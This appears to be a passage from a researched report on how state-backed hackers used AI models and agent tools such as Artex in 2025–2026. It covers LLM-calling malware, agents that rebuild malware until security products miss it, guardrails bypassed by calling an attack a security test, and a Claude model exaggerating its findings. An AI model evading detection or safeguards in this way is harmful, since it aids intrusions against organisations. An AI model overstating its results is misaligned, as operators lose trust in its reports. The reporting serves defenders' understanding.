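Some experts found the choice of Claude strange. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would be more likely to build something in-house, where no American company could monitor it. She suggested that the hackers had wanted the US government to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. That seems more likely, since groups from all four countries had been using American chatbots since at least 2024 and presumably not all of them wanted publicity.

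Anthropic's evidence that the hackers were a Chinese state group included their network infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours. The hackers kept to a Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and stopped for a national holiday. Working hours alone would be weak evidence, because other people share the time zone and a careful group could imitate the pattern. Klein said the company had further evidence it could not disclose.

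The critics mostly argued that the campaign was less new than Anthropic implied, or that nobody outside the company could verify the details. Few suggested that Anthropic had made it up.

### Russian malware that consults a model

In a second state case, Russian hackers built malware that uses an LLM after infecting a computer, rather than having a model direct the attack. The malware sends a request to the LLM over the internet, receives commands in return and runs them. Its author doesn't have to write every command in advance, and the commands can vary from one infection to the next, which makes them harder for security software to recognise. But the malware has to contact the model, so a defender may notice the connection or the provider may cut it off.

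Ukraine's government described malware of this kind in July 2025, and NBC News linked it to Russian intelligence. In November, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used AI to write malware scripts for attacks on Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios. The two reports probably describe the same malware and therefore a single advance. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), the model generated the instructions "in real time".

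Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, testified alongside Graham in December. He said Google had now seen government-backed hackers use LLM-calling malware in real operations, and called this development "still nascent". Menn did not mention the Russian malware in either of his 2025 articles, although it would have given him an example of state-backed hacking that did not depend on Anthropic.

Russian hackers have since gone further. In September 2026, Anthropic described a group, apparently the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole mail from at least two makers of drone components. People still chose the targets and adjusted the workflows. Two months later, Google and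 its security subsidiary Mandiant reported an AI framework that exploited known, already patched flaws with no human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*). In the Chinese campaign a year earlier, Claude needed a person's approval to exploit a flaw.

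## Where the accounts disagree and what the evidence shows

OpenAI thought its models added little to ordinary hacking techniques, while Anthropic thought a model that could run those techniques itself was a serious change. Evidence from 2026 helps to decide between these views, but it also raises questions about how much of this activity AI companies can still see and whether poor security helps hackers more than AI does.

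### Is doing old things faster a new capability?

Microsoft leaned towards the modest view in a March 2026 report on how attackers use AI. Most of the misuse it had seen involved asking language models for text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided when to act. After a break-in, hackers still used models mainly for research. They might ask a model to explain an unfamiliar network or pick out the valuable files, but they moved through the network themselves.

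Microsoft's main example was North Korean job fraud. A group called Jasper Sleet asked AI for lists of plausible names, put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents with the app Faceswap, and disguised their accents in interviews with voice-changing software. Once hired, the workers used AI to answer colleagues' messages and write code. A capable fraudster could do most of this without AI, but keeping up several false identities at once would take far more effort.

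Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*, published in October 2026, gives evidence of how fast AI lets hackers work. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 decoy files that the North Korean group Onyx Sleet had made in August and September, dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft still judged that people were directing North Korea's operations. The files don't show how many people fell for them.

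In March Microsoft had also written that hackers were only experimenting with AI agents and that it had not seen them used at scale, but that changed within months. Over the summer a Chinese engineer released Artex, an open-source program for testing network security. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents run the tools needed to reach it. Hackers soon adapted it for attacks. In November the FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said such programs had progressed "from experimental use to sustained, multi-objective offensive operations".

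There may also have been an earlier state-backed case. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that suspected Chinese hackers had used eight AI agents to breach a Taiwanese government network over four days in July. This account is third-hand, from Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

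Microsoft wrote that Artex "does not introduce new attack techniques", according to *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026). But Microsoft also said the program could get from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access in minutes. A security team that takes a day to investigate an alert would be too late to prevent that access, even if it recognised every step.

Speed has drawbacks for spies, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said users of Artex were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hacked the big American phone companies, went unnoticed in some of them for years. It would have struggled to do that with a program that bombards its targets. Microsoft nevertheless reported that Salt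 Typhoon now uses Artex, perhaps for jobs where staying hidden matters less.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report made the boldest claim about the combined effect of speed and scale, that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation" (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). In one case, two Chinese undergraduates had Claude search for software flaws around the clock, and one of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, since Claude had exaggerated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign.

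The Russian-aligned campaign described in the report was unusually broad, targeting more than 20 organisations. The operator stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent days working out its design, which also revealed details of an unannounced product. The operator also broke into hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach guests and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic said campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

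A Russian intelligence service already has skilled operators, so AI mostly increases how much each of them can do. The undergraduates may not have found any zero-days without it. OpenAI's verdict of "incremental" is therefore more defensible for established state groups than for newcomers. Anthropic also said it had picked its most notable cases and they "aren't typical misuse", so they are little evidence of how common such campaigns are.

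In British government tests, AI models took over a simulated company network without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network, called Zero Energy, in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had given Zero Energy stronger security than the test network that Claude Mythos Preview first beat in April, and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

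The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A state-backed group would have to get around the safeguards on the public versions or steal a model. Theft is a real possibility, given that the Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

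The test cannot show how well these models would do against a company with an alert security team. But OpenAI's 2024 finding that its model gave hackers little they couldn't get from public tools clearly doesn't apply to models that can take over a hardened network on their own.

### Can AI companies still see the hackers?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic could describe hackers' requests because the hackers used products those companies controlled. Artex makes it less likely that they can do so, because it has no model of its own and works with almost any. Users can connect it to Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' systems it analysed. The Flash models were capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no guardrails when users presented an attack as a security test.

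Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier considered having AI models report malicious requests to the authorities. He thought this "could buy us a few months at best", because models on private machines won't send such reports. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint similarly described a "major visibility gap for defenders" as attackers moved to their own hardware.

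When hackers use a Chinese company's online service, that company can still read their requests, but American investigators probably can't. The Russian malware LameHug got its instructions from a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model running in the cloud, according to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*. Whichever company hosted that copy may have been able to see the malware's requests, but the requests did not go through OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

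The FBI's findings may overstate how far state hackers have moved to Chinese models. Criminals use Artex too, and investigators can most easily study systems that are left exposed. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet. A careful spy agency is less likely to leave its panel open, and it may choose a different model.

American companies can still catch some state hackers. Anthropic found the Russian-aligned operator in 2026, when cheap Chinese models were widely available. But an AI provider's record of an attack is less useful when the hackers use a stolen account, because the record is under an innocent customer's name. Amazon found groups linked to China using Artex to steal credentials for AI models, then using the stolen access to look for more.

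Anthropic also saw some requests that users had not meant to send it. In its September report, it accused the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own. One forwarded request included surveillance footage of a person the user was tracking, and Anthropic thought the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A hacker who picks a Chinese service may therefore still be visible to an American company, but it would be unwise to rely on this because the forwarding could stop at any time.

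The reported breaches of CIA and FBI systems show that such attacks can also come to light through their victims. The New York Times first reported in November 2026 that spy agencies had found a breach of an intelligence system, with early signs pointing to China. On 4 December its reporters Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush wrote that officials had become more confident of China's involvement and that the hackers had used Artex. According to Constantin, officials and experts thought that hackers linked to China had probably also used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

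The reported details are less dramatic than the headlines. The system that the CIA shared with other agencies was unclassified and used to analyse open-source intelligence, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's headline referred to "classified" systems, but the Reuters story beneath it called the networks "sensitive". The Times said it was unclear how significant the breaches were. Reuters could not verify the report, and the White House, the FBI and China's embassy did not immediately respond to its questions.

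Even so, the evidence is broader than it was for the 2025 espionage campaign, for which Menn had only Anthropic's account. US officials blamed China, though only in remarks to reporters, and the Texas security firm SpyCloud gave the Times research from a server that the hackers had apparently rented. If the hackers ran Artex on a DeepSeek model, as most users in the FBI's sample apparently did, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose.

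### Do the tools matter more than weak defences?

Artex typically attacks known flaws that the target hasn't patched. Installing updates promptly would defeat many of those attempts, so its success depends partly on the defenders. Menn's November 2025 article, which the Daily Herald reprinted, was mainly about weak defence. He opened by writing that the federal government's ability to counter hacking was declining "just as artificial intelligence supercharges those threats".

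Most of his evidence concerned the decline. CISA had lost a third of its staff, partly because President Trump was angry about its past warnings on foreign propaganda and partly because the White House wanted smaller payrolls. An internal memo put the vacancy rate at about 40 percent "across key mission areas". Congress had not confirmed a new director for CISA or for the National Security Agency. The Federal Communications Commission had voted to drop security standards for phone companies that dated from the discovery of Salt Typhoon's attacks.

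Chris Krebs, CISA's founding director, told Menn that "headcount is down, and capacity is gutted". Trump had fired him for saying nobody hacked the 2020 election, so he is hardly neutral, but the staffing figures don't depend on his account. Anne Neuberger, who advised President Biden on cybersecurity, said dropping the telecom rules left some of the country's most valuable networks unsecured.

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told Menn that the government had lost the wrong people, namely young staff still on probation and senior staff who qualified for buyouts. He is executive director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which checks each year how far the government has carried out the commission's 82 recommendations. It had just concluded for the first time that US defences had weakened. Of the four, Jane Lute, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, made the strongest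 claim about AI, writing that attackers now had "a vastly more powerful set of tools".

Menn included the administration's replies. CISA's spokeswoman said the agency was "steadfastly fulfilling its core mission". A senior official said that some progress had to stay secret and that CISA's earlier overreach justified the cuts. The FCC called the old rules "unlawful and ineffective" and said that phone companies had individually agreed to improve their security. Menn himself credited CISA with continuing to warn companies of attacks during the government shutdown and with ordering agencies to act within days in urgent cases. He also credited a federal task force with banning the software provider Acronis from intelligence contracts.

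These replies mostly dispute what the cuts mean, not whether they happened, so Menn's case that staffing and leadership declined is strong. His case that the decline had already helped hackers is weaker, since he named no attack that succeeded because of the cuts. Salt Typhoon had broken into the phone companies before Trump returned to office, which suggests that serious weaknesses existed even when CISA had more staff.

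Events in 2026 don't settle that question either. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* describes a breach of an FBI surveillance network in March, months before anyone could have used Artex. ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* reports that in August the government said Chinese hackers had breached all three agencies and announced that it had disabled their malware. The breaches support Menn's concern about weak defences, but the government's response supports the administration's claim that it was still fighting back.

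CISA's position remained poor for much of the year. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer and had not received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although other agencies had. Trump's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, while CISA's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. Some experts doubted that CISA had protected critical infrastructure effectively even before the cuts. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, to lead the agency, according to *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, from the site that published DiMolfetta (2026).

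Menn's word "supercharges" fits 2026 better than 2025. He attributed the sentence containing it to interviews with officials and outside experts, but the word is his. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the quarter in which the article appeared and describes hackers achieving "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, phishing and malware development. Four months after the article, Microsoft still had not seen hackers using agents at scale. Anthropic's espionage case best supported a stronger word, but it involved only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

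Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) reports that by December 2026 officials and specialists were saying AI was "turbocharging" both criminals and intelligence agencies. They could point to the Artex attacks. Menn was early rather than wrong, and the change he described was mainly a gain in speed and volume.

Other experts think familiar security measures can still work. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, recommended monitoring AI agents, limiting what they may do and watching for unusual behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne rejected the idea that AI could "hack everything". However, they were mostly discussing agents that escape their developers' control, so their arguments apply only partly to agents directed by a government.

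Schneier's essay is more relevant. He noted that the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had responded to AI hacking with advice that security professionals had been giving for decades. The agencies described the advice as more urgent rather than new. That fits Artex's reliance on known flaws and familiar tools. But Artex intrusions often exploited trust that organisations had already granted, Todd writes in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, and software updates don't stop an intruder who comes in through a trusted supplier or a valid connection.

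Ordinary controls also need someone to act on them. Microsoft said defenders could recognise Artex by its sudden bursts of varied requests, but that is little help if a burst comes at night and nobody looks at it until morning. Zero Energy's stronger controls did not stop OpenAI's models when no security team was there to respond. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

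Large companies can pay for round-the-clock monitoring, but many smaller ones need outside help. Menn reported that layoffs in October 2025 hit a CISA team that contacted likely targets and explained the protections available to them.
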